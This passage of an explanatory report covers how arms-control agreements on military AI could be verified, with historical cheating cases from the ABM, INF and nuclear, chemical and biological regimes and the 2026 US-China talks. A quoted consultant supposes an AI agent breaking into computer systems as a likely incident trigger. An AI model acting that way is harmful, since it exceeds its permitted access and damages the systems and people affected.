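# Verification and Compliance in Arms-Control Agreements on Military AI

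## What verification and compliance mean for military AI

Verification is the gathering and assessing of evidence on whether a party to an agreement is meeting its obligations. Compliance is whether the party is in fact meeting them, whether or not anyone can prove it. Both terms developed around missiles, warheads and chemical plants, which states have been checking on one another's territory for decades. Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop, operate or use in weapons, command systems and planning. It is a newer subject for arms control and has no known verified agreement, so claims about how one would work rest on older arms control, technical proposals and formal models of how rivals behave.

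Suppose two rival powers agree not to field drones that choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Both have a reason to sign, because they fear an accident that starts a war. They also have a reason to cheat, because a drone that needs no radio link to an operator keeps working when the enemy jams the radio. A year later, one side films the other's exercise from the air and sees forty drones hit forty targets within a minute. The film cannot show whether forty operators each approved a strike, one officer approved a list beforehand, or nobody approved anything, because the drones look the same in every case.

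Monitoring is the collection of observations, for example by filming the exercise, intercepting the radio traffic or visiting the base. Verification includes monitoring and a judgement about whether the observations show that a party is meeting its obligation. Enforcement is whatever the parties do once they conclude that one of them has broken the agreement, from a private protest to sanctions or building the forbidden weapon themselves.

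Any of these can fail while the others work. A state may comply fully and still not convince its rival, because it cannot show that its operators were at their screens. Verification will be poor despite excellent monitoring if the parties never agreed whether one officer's approval of a list counts as approval. A correct finding of cheating also has no effect unless someone acts on it.

How much verification an agreement needs is disputed. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that, historically, an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether states comply, and that fear of a rival retaliating in kind has mattered far more. If they are right, negotiators should put more effort into verification than into legal form, because a state cannot respond to a violation it has not detected. They also note that the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster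 munitions have succeeded without formal inspections. But in their account, arms control has worked best for weapons of modest military value, and few military leaders would consider AI's value modest.

### How AI systems are made and run

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very long list of numbers, called weights, and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers produce the weights in a training run, during which a computer feeds the model data, measures how far its output falls short of what the engineers want, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. Engineers then save the final weights in a file. Running the model means loading that file into a computer and giving the model new input, such as a question or a camera image, to get an answer.

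AI chips are processors that carry out large numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, can perform roughly a thousand trillion operations a second. Compute means this computing power, whether measured in operations or in chips.

Some arithmetic shows why the difference between training and running matters to an inspector. Take a language model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes each they fill 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Suppose that engineers train the model on 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Their usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token:

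6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would take 2,000 of these chips about three months. The chips alone would draw about 1.4 megawatts. Training on this scale needs a building, a power supply and a large purchase of specialised hardware, which an outsider might notice. But one copy of the finished model can run on a single server with eight of the same chips, which fits in a cupboard.

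Watching large computing sites would help with an agreement on the most capable general models, but hardly at all with one on small autonomous weapons, such as the drones in the example above. Software that recognises vehicles in a camera image can have a few million weights, and a small team can train it on one workstation. A state can also skip the large training run by starting from a model that a company has released to the public.

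### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

A ballistic missile is bulky and has one purpose. Satellites can photograph its silo, and an inspector who counts ten missiles on Monday can expect to find ten on Tuesday unless a lorry has delivered or removed one. Witnesses can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching its owner cut it up, but watching an owner delete an AI model proves very little, because the owner may have kept a perfect copy elsewhere.

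Civilian use adds a second difficulty. Lamberth and Scharre liken AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and note that private firms and research organisations do most of the development. A model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs can count cars for city planners or locate tanks for an artillery battery, so an inspector who finds it learns little about how its owner intends to use it. The spread of the technology also means more states would have to join an agreement for it to work.

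A finding about software applies only to the version inspected, at the time of the inspection. An inspector may establish that a drone's software waits for an operator's approval, and that same night a technician can load an update that removes the wait without changing the airframe, camera or radio. Engineers can alter the model itself with further training, often at a tiny fraction of the original cost. They can also leave the weights alone and change the model's instructions, or connect it to equipment that it could not command before.

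Even if the owner cooperates, an inspector can't learn what a model will do by reading its file, because nobody can yet reliably translate billions of weights into a list of behaviors. The inspector has to run the model on a sample of situations, which the owner may have guessed in advance. Granting access is also riskier than it is with hardware such as missiles, because an inspector who copies the weights leaves with the capability itself. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the general problem that enough openness to reassure a rival may also expose weaknesses the rival can exploit.

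Lamberth and Scharre regard a ban on all military AI as unworkable, but they think states could prohibit particular uses if the terms were clear and each side had some way to check compliance. They suggest intrusive inspections, limits on features that an outsider can observe (a system's size, weight, payload or behavior), and restrictions on computing hardware. No treaty on military AI has put these proposals into practice.

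### Arms control, confidence-building and imposed limits

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control broadly, as agreements by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons. Under this definition, an agreement can be informal and need not involve inspectors. A 2026 analysis on the security-policy site War on the Rocks uses the term more narrowly, with verification and enforcement as the hallmarks of arms control. In both usages, arms control restricts what a party may do.

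Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make military forces less opaque and keep rivals talking, so that neither blunders into a war. They do not require a party to reduce its arsenal. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to head off miscalculation. Such measures are easy to drop, as War on the Rocks notes: in 2023 Russia announced that it would no longer share information on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement for exchanging military data. Confidence-building can overlap with verification, since the Vienna Document also entitles its members to a quota of on-site inspections, though it does not cap the size of their forces.

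When victors impose arms limits on a defeated state, as they did on Germany after 1918 and Iraq after 1991, the state opens its sites under threat and gets no right to inspect the victors in return. Rivals who negotiate as equals can walk away, and they generally accept only inspections that they are willing to have applied to both sides. Inspectors in a defeated state may therefore get far more access than any rival would grant, but its government also has far more reason to resent them.

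### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far exchanged assurances about human control and agreed on ways to talk, but neither has agreed to let the other verify those assurances.

The oldest of these assurances dates from 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It includes no verification measures. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or accountability mechanisms and the nuclear powers have held no sustained discussions on how to implement it. He worries about commanders under pressure choosing from options that an algorithm has drawn up. A government could run its nuclear command that way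 and still claim that a human made the decision.

In September 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi met at the White House and agreed to more talks. The American account called these the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and said they were for exchanging views on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the Dialogue would meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. War on the Rocks classes both the Dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures because they don't restrain either country's AI and have no verification or enforcement.

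Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that before the incident channel could operate, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Even a well-run channel would rely on self-reporting. Each side would learn only what the other chose to disclose, and the arrangement would give it no way to find out what had been left out.

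According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi would advance the Dialogue in Shenzhen. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met there on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions no separate session of the Dialogue. It is unclear whether the summit took the place of the exchange due by November.

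It is also unclear what the presidents agreed. Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the same interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a single drone's choice of a single target, while the second would leave that choice to the machine if a person had ordered the operation. Xi spoke more generally, saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the state news agency's account carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. A monitor therefore has nothing definite to look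 for, because the understanding is oral and exists in two versions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also observed that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

The political signs are mixed. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that the leaders of China, Russia and the United States also declared in Shenzhen that they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, had expired in February. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. Those controls restrict a rival's compute, but Washington imposed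 them alone, and they place no obligations on the United States. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have a wider membership but have produced less than most members wanted. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and has no inspection system. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to continue discussions and develop new rules within two years, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Around 100 countries had backed legally binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the final text left open whether any future measures would be binding. Stanciuc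 (2026) reported in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia had blocked a mandate for formal treaty negotiations. Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the convention, where one state could not block the others. That might produce a treaty sooner, but quite possibly without the states whose weapons most need checking.

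## How past arms control agreements handled cheating

The evidence on how states cheat, and how others find out, comes from agreements on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight each provides. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the treaties, has no oversight. Under the strictest treaties, an independent body has a right of access and can confirm what states report. Others have members report on themselves with nobody checking, or only let them raise concerns with one another.

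The count is rough. It came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, in which about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students used a database from Uppsala University in Sweden. Wan and colleagues list SALT, the American-Soviet missile talks of the 1970s, as part of an infrastructure of independent inspection, although the two sides relied on satellites and never inspected each other's sites under it. Wan and colleagues also report no new agreements with independent verification in the 2000s, but in 2006 five Central Asian states signed a treaty that bans nuclear weapons from their region and requires international inspections. A recount may confirm the 40 per cent figure, but the figure does not measure cheating, because the presence of inspectors does not show whether states kept a treaty.

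### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but lets them keep whatever types and quantities they can justify for peaceful purposes such as vaccine research. It has no inspectorate. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

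The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. It placed much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, while the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible, and outsiders could not visit the site to check.

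Firm evidence came in October 1989, 14 years after the convention entered into force, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme much larger than Western intelligence agencies had imagined. The British and American governments confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. Soviet officials insisted that the work was defensive, and in January 1991 they let a British and American team tour four sites, where it got evasive answers. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. That year Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to settle the remaining doubts through site visits, as the Arms Control Association's research paper *On-Site Inspections* recounts. The visits lapsed within a few years without Russia opening its military biological laboratories, and the US State Department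 has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing commercial and biodefence secrets. Wan and colleagues warn that efforts to verify limits on military AI could also fail, partly because AI has civilian uses. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the comparison, because its Biopreparat institutes also did real pharmaceutical work and satellite photographs could not show what their staff were growing.

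### The ABM Treaty and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's long-range missiles. Each could defend two small areas until 1974, when they cut the limit to one. American supporters reasoned that if neither country could shield itself from retaliation, neither would gain by striking first.

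The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not provide for inspections. Each side relied on its national technical means, chiefly satellites, and the negotiators chose a limit that satellites could check. A nationwide defence needs very large radars to track incoming warheads. A state might stockpile interceptors in secret, but such a radar took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build and was far too big to hide, according to Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, where they could warn of an attack but would be less useful for directing a defence. It did not restrict radars for tracking satellites in this way. The United States had asked for the right to approve those radars, then only for advance notice of them, and the Soviet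 Union had refused both requests.

In July 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, over 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east. Its taller building eventually reached 270 feet (82 metres). Analysts estimated that construction had begun in 1981 or 1982, so the site had been in the open for a year or more before they found it. Some observers blamed the delay on inadequate surveillance. Koch and colleagues point out that analysts also had no particular reason to search that region.

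Soviet negotiators replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and that nobody could judge its compliance before it began to operate. Its design and position were poorly suited to that purpose. The Central Intelligence Agency concluded in 1986 that the radar was mainly for detecting and tracking ballistic missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network. US agencies all agreed that the radar broke the treaty, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. Pentagon officials believed that Moscow had picked the site to direct a nationwide defence, while members of Congress who toured the radar in 1987 thought it poorly suited to that. Former Soviet officials later explained that a lawful site near Norilsk, in the far north, lay on permafrost and would have been expensive to build on and difficult to supply. They had known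 that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty, but expected Washington to treat the violation as a technicality.

The United States demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. Gorbachev's government first offered to stop work if the Americans stopped modernising their own radars in Greenland and Britain. It then offered to remove the equipment in exchange for an American pledge to stay in the treaty, and finally to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States refused each offer. In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called it a "clear violation". Shevardnadze claimed that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth. Koch and colleagues do not believe him, because in 1987 he had co-signed a memorandum on the Soviet negotiating position.

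They credit the outcome to steady American pressure and Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. It is hard to tell how much the pressure contributed, because Washington backed it with few penalties. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan stopped observing the limits of an earlier, unratified missile treaty in response to Soviet violations in general, but he took no measures aimed at the radar itself. In March 1987 he told Congress that the Soviet Union would have to comply with existing agreements before it could have new ones, but he signed a new agreement that December while the radar was still standing.

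### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan signed, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and never to have any again. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal.

Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes checks that had no precedent between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, then let the other's inspectors visit the sites to confirm the numbers. The inspectors also watched crews crush, burn, explode or cut up the missiles. By the end of May 1991, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

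Short-notice inspections were meant to catch anyone who kept or rebuilt a stock of banned missiles. A team gave at least 16 hours' warning and named the site only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop any missiles leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors recorded what they saw, including anything ambiguous, but their governments decided whether it amounted to a violation. *On-Site Inspections* counts 851 inspections of all kinds over the 13 years. American inspectors also kept a permanent watch at a missile factory in Votkinsk, where they X-rayed departing canisters to check that none held a banned missile.

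The inspections ended in 2001. *On-Site Inspections*, written about three years later, said that continuing them after 1991 was probably "verification overkill". According to the United States, Russia was flight-testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the end of the 2000s. The treaty let a party test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. US intelligence officials said that Russia had fired the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one, and had combined the two kinds of test to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

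Washington raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russian officials first said they did not know which missile the Americans meant. After Washington named it in 2017, they acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. They also accused the United States of violations, mainly that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 they showed a launcher and a canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. American representatives did not attend, and seeing the canister could not have established the missile's range.

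The United States tried talks and then sanctions on companies involved in Russia's 9M729 missile programme, and in December 2018 NATO endorsed its finding that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile that month. Russia kept the 9M729. Washington never published the intelligence behind its accusation, so outsiders have had to rely largely on the word of the United States and its allies.

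Koch and colleagues conclude that the negotiators let the inspections expire too soon. But the short-notice inspections excluded missile factories, so even if they had continued, they might have missed the new missile until Russia sent it to a base that inspectors could visit.

### Nuclear safeguards in North Korea

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets states without nuclear weapons run reactors as long as they do not use nuclear material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks this through a system called safeguards. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and compare the results with the state's accounts.

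North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples from the equipment and the waste. Part of any batch of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so a laboratory can work out when someone purified the batch. The samples pointed to several operations over several years, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted.

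American satellite images then showed two places where North Korea appeared to be hiding waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors had exposed the false declaration in less than a year, though the work they examined was by then two or three years old.

The United States considered bombing the reactor site but instead negotiated the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years at the known sites. In 2002 American officials, citing intelligence on North Korean purchases, accused the country of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea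 later denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Koch and colleagues argue that Kim Jong Il, who led North Korea from 1994, compromised only under military threat, and then only temporarily. The 1994 nuclear freeze is a weak test of this, because North Korea was under threat and was offered fuel and reactors at the same time.

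The International Atomic Energy Agency had long checked only the sites that states declared, a gap that Iraq exploited before 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors access to more of a country's nuclear industry and lets them take environmental samples at other locations.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits declared plants and watches members destroy their stocks. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection at a suspicious site on another member's territory. No member had done so by about 2004, according to *On-Site Inspections*, and none later used the procedure against Syria.

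Syria stayed outside the convention until 2013. That August, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held suburban area near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then worked out a deal with Russia under which Syria joined the convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had removed the last of them by June 2014.

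Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. OPCW specialists began reviewing it in 2014 and repeatedly found gaps, as well as traces of agents that Syria had not declared. Reports of chlorine attacks began the same year. The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed Syria to keep chlorine for uses such as water treatment, but not to use it as a weapon. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, partly because impurities in the sarin matched the chemicals that Syria had declared. Syria denied having any chemical weapons left, and both Syria and Russia disputed the findings.

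The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within days of the Khan Shaykhun attack, and joined Britain and France in further strikes after another attack in 2018. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint investigators' mandate. OPCW members, who can make decisions without unanimity, voted to let the organisation's own staff identify perpetrators, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. None of this produced a full account of the stockpile. The OPCW got a better chance to compile one after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities invited its inspectors in.

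### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran hid its nuclear work mostly before its 2015 nuclear deal. An exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders exposed another at Fordow in 2009. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs need about 90. Under the deal, Iran capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, kept only a small stock and accepted closer inspection, and in return other governments lifted sanctions.

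The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits on enrichment. President Donald Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. In July 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits, announcing each step as it took it. The inspectors confirmed the first breaches within days. Iran described the breaches as a lawful response to the American withdrawal.

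The IAEA was meanwhile asking about traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 its board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by failing to co-operate on those questions since 2019, according to a later IAEA report reproduced by the Iranian publication Tabnak in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In September Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for their return, but that month Britain, France and Germany prompted the UN to restore its sanctions, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

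A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the heavy fighting subsided in April. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have not returned to the bombed sites. In September the IAEA board also referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Before June 2025, the IAEA carried out inspections in Iran almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported in November 2026 that the agency could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, most of the way to bomb grade, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency had never seen inside an enrichment plant at Isfahan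 that Iran declared in 2025. The agency has not concluded that Iran diverted any of this material to weapons, but it can no longer rule that out.

Military strikes on Iran's nuclear plants ended the inspections that had kept track of its uranium. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover, and The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. Iran further complains that Washington's offer of $20 million for information on the nuclear programme might tempt inspectors to spy. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, says a state may not suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany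 accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November.

### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. The two sides exchanged data on their forces, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, which may carry several, so inspectors could choose a missile and check how many it held.

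The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, saying that sanctions and flight restrictions kept its inspectors from travelling on equal terms. The United States declared Russia in violation in January 2023. The next month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, though his government promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States then stopped sharing its own data.

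Russia committed this violation openly by turning inspectors away. It became harder to judge whether Russia had also exceeded the treaty's limits. The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that Washington never accused Russia of doing so. In the article, Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, says that US intelligence could tell by its own means whether Russia was keeping its promises. The State Department was less sure, reporting in January 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024 and that it could not confirm compliance.

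In September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally keep to New START's limits for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government did not formally reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Six days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would observe the limits for as long as the United States did. Washington wants a new treaty that covers Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and also wants limits on China's growing arsenal, but China declined in February to join disarmament negotiations.

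The joint declaration from Shenzhen in November has not changed this. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said the leaders' meeting could be a starting point but gave no grounds for expecting formal talks soon, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启*, 2026).

### How the violations came to light

Agreed checks caught some of these violations, while a defector and American intelligence revealed others. IAEA sampling exposed North Korea's false plutonium declaration, and OPCW specialists found gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration. Satellites, the ABM Treaty's agreed means of verification, detected the Krasnoyarsk radar. A defector exposed the Soviet biological programme ten years after an accident had raised suspicions. American intelligence detected Russia's 9M729 missile after the INF inspections had ended. It also detected North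 Korea's enrichment work while inspectors were monitoring only the frozen plutonium sites.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, takes a more favourable view of the nuclear record. He finds that the strongest verification systems had "zero known major failures", while the older IAEA safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared sites. He includes the INF Treaty among the strongest and counts the development of a banned missile, the 9M729, as a violation the system detected. That is fair if the system includes national intelligence, but the case is not evidence that inspectors can find violations.

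Baker's word "known" also matters, because no such record can include violations that nobody discovered. If eight violations were discovered, the true total could be ten or eighty. The average delay before discovery is also likely to be understated, since it excludes programmes that have stayed hidden, even for 30 years. The record also leaves out successes in which a government decided not to cheat because it expected to be caught.

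The delays below run from the start of the violation, or from the agreement's entry into force if that came later, to the first strong evidence of the violation.

| Agreement and violation | How others found out | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention: Soviet weapons programme | Defector, after an accident had raised suspicions | About 14 years | Private protests and site visits; Russia admitted the programme in 1992 |
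| ABM Treaty: Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellites, the treaty's own means of checking | 1 to 2 years from the start of construction | Six years of diplomatic pressure; the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it |
| INF Treaty: 9M729 missile | US intelligence, after inspections had ended | Roughly 5 years from early tests to the first private accusation | Talks and sanctions, then US withdrawal in 2019 |
| Nuclear safeguards: North Korea's undeclared plutonium | IAEA sampling, with help from US satellite images | 2 to 3 years | Military threat, then a freeze in return for fuel and reactors |
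| Agreed Framework and safeguards: North Korea's uranium enrichment | US intelligence on purchases | Probably several years; the starting date is uncertain | End of fuel deliveries; North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: Syria's incomplete declaration and later attacks | OPCW review, then investigations of attacks | Months for the first gaps; over 3 years for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun | Air strikes and suspension of voting rights |
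| Iran nuclear deal: enrichment above the limits | Iran announced it and the IAEA confirmed it | Days | Return of UN sanctions in 2025; Israel and the United States also bombed nuclear sites |
| New START: refusal of inspections | Russia refused openly | None | The United States withheld its own data; the treaty expired in 2026 |

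## Defining what an agreement restricts

Some of these disputes depended on the wording of a treaty. The Soviet Union could defend the Krasnoyarsk radar as a space tracker, which the ABM Treaty allowed inland. According to the United States, Russia used a rule that allowed tests of ship and aircraft missiles to disguise its development of the 9M729. In both cases, the negotiators had allowed something that looked much like what they had forbidden. The problem is worse for limits on military AI, because a lawful drone and a forbidden one may differ only in their software.

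### Conditions that helped earlier limits to last

Lamberth and Scharre reviewed past attempts to restrict weapons and asked why some succeeded. They group the conditions for success under desirability (whether states want the limit) and feasibility (whether states can make it work).

The desirability of restricting a weapon depends on its military value, weighed against how cruel or destabilising governments think it is. Most states have renounced chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but the states that have them find them too useful to give up. Lamberth and Scharre argue that fear of retaliation makes states comply. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

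A limit is feasible if it clearly defines what it restricts, if states can comply and verify that others do, and if few states need to agree. Defining the restriction is hard when a weapon is new. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without breaking the letter of the rule. Complying can also be hard, even for a government that intends to. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, but in August 1940 German crews strayed off target and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint soon collapsed. An autonomous weapon that misidentified its target could end a truce in the same way.

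The 1995 ban on blinding lasers met most of these conditions. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, as the Center for a New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) points out, so they gave up little by agreeing.

Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules with exceptions. The American-Soviet missile treaties, whose rules were very complicated, departed from this pattern. It helped that only two states had to agree and that the treaties restricted what those states built in peacetime rather than how they fought. An American-Chinese limit on large computing sites would share both advantages, but a worldwide rule on how weapons choose targets in battle would have neither.

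These conditions come from a reading of history, not a statistical test, and they are hard to separate. For example, states may have found it easy to write a clear ban on blinding lasers because few armed forces wanted them. But the conditions do suggest avoiding a ban on all military AI, which Lamberth and Scharre compare to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "no industrialization". They also see some advantage in acting early, since armed forces give up a weapon more readily before they rely on it.

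### Five kinds of limit

An agreement could restrict what armed forces do with AI, which weapons they own, how much computing power goes into AI, or what they may keep secret. The table compares five such limits using the same four questions. Its entries are illustrative and do not come from any treaty.

| Limit | Unit counted | What an outsider could observe | What counts as a breach | Civilian activity affected |
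|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use: AI may not authorise a nuclear launch | A launch decision | Almost nothing before a launch | A launch order that no person decided on, or a system set up to give one | Almost none |
| Ban on a type of autonomous weapon | A weapon with the forbidden function | Its body, sensors and behaviour in exercises, but not its software | Building, owning or using one, depending on the text | Makers of drones and driverless vehicles |
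| Cap on platforms | An aircraft, ship or vehicle above a set size | Numbers at bases, ports and factories | One more than the cap | Makers and owners of similar commercial craft |
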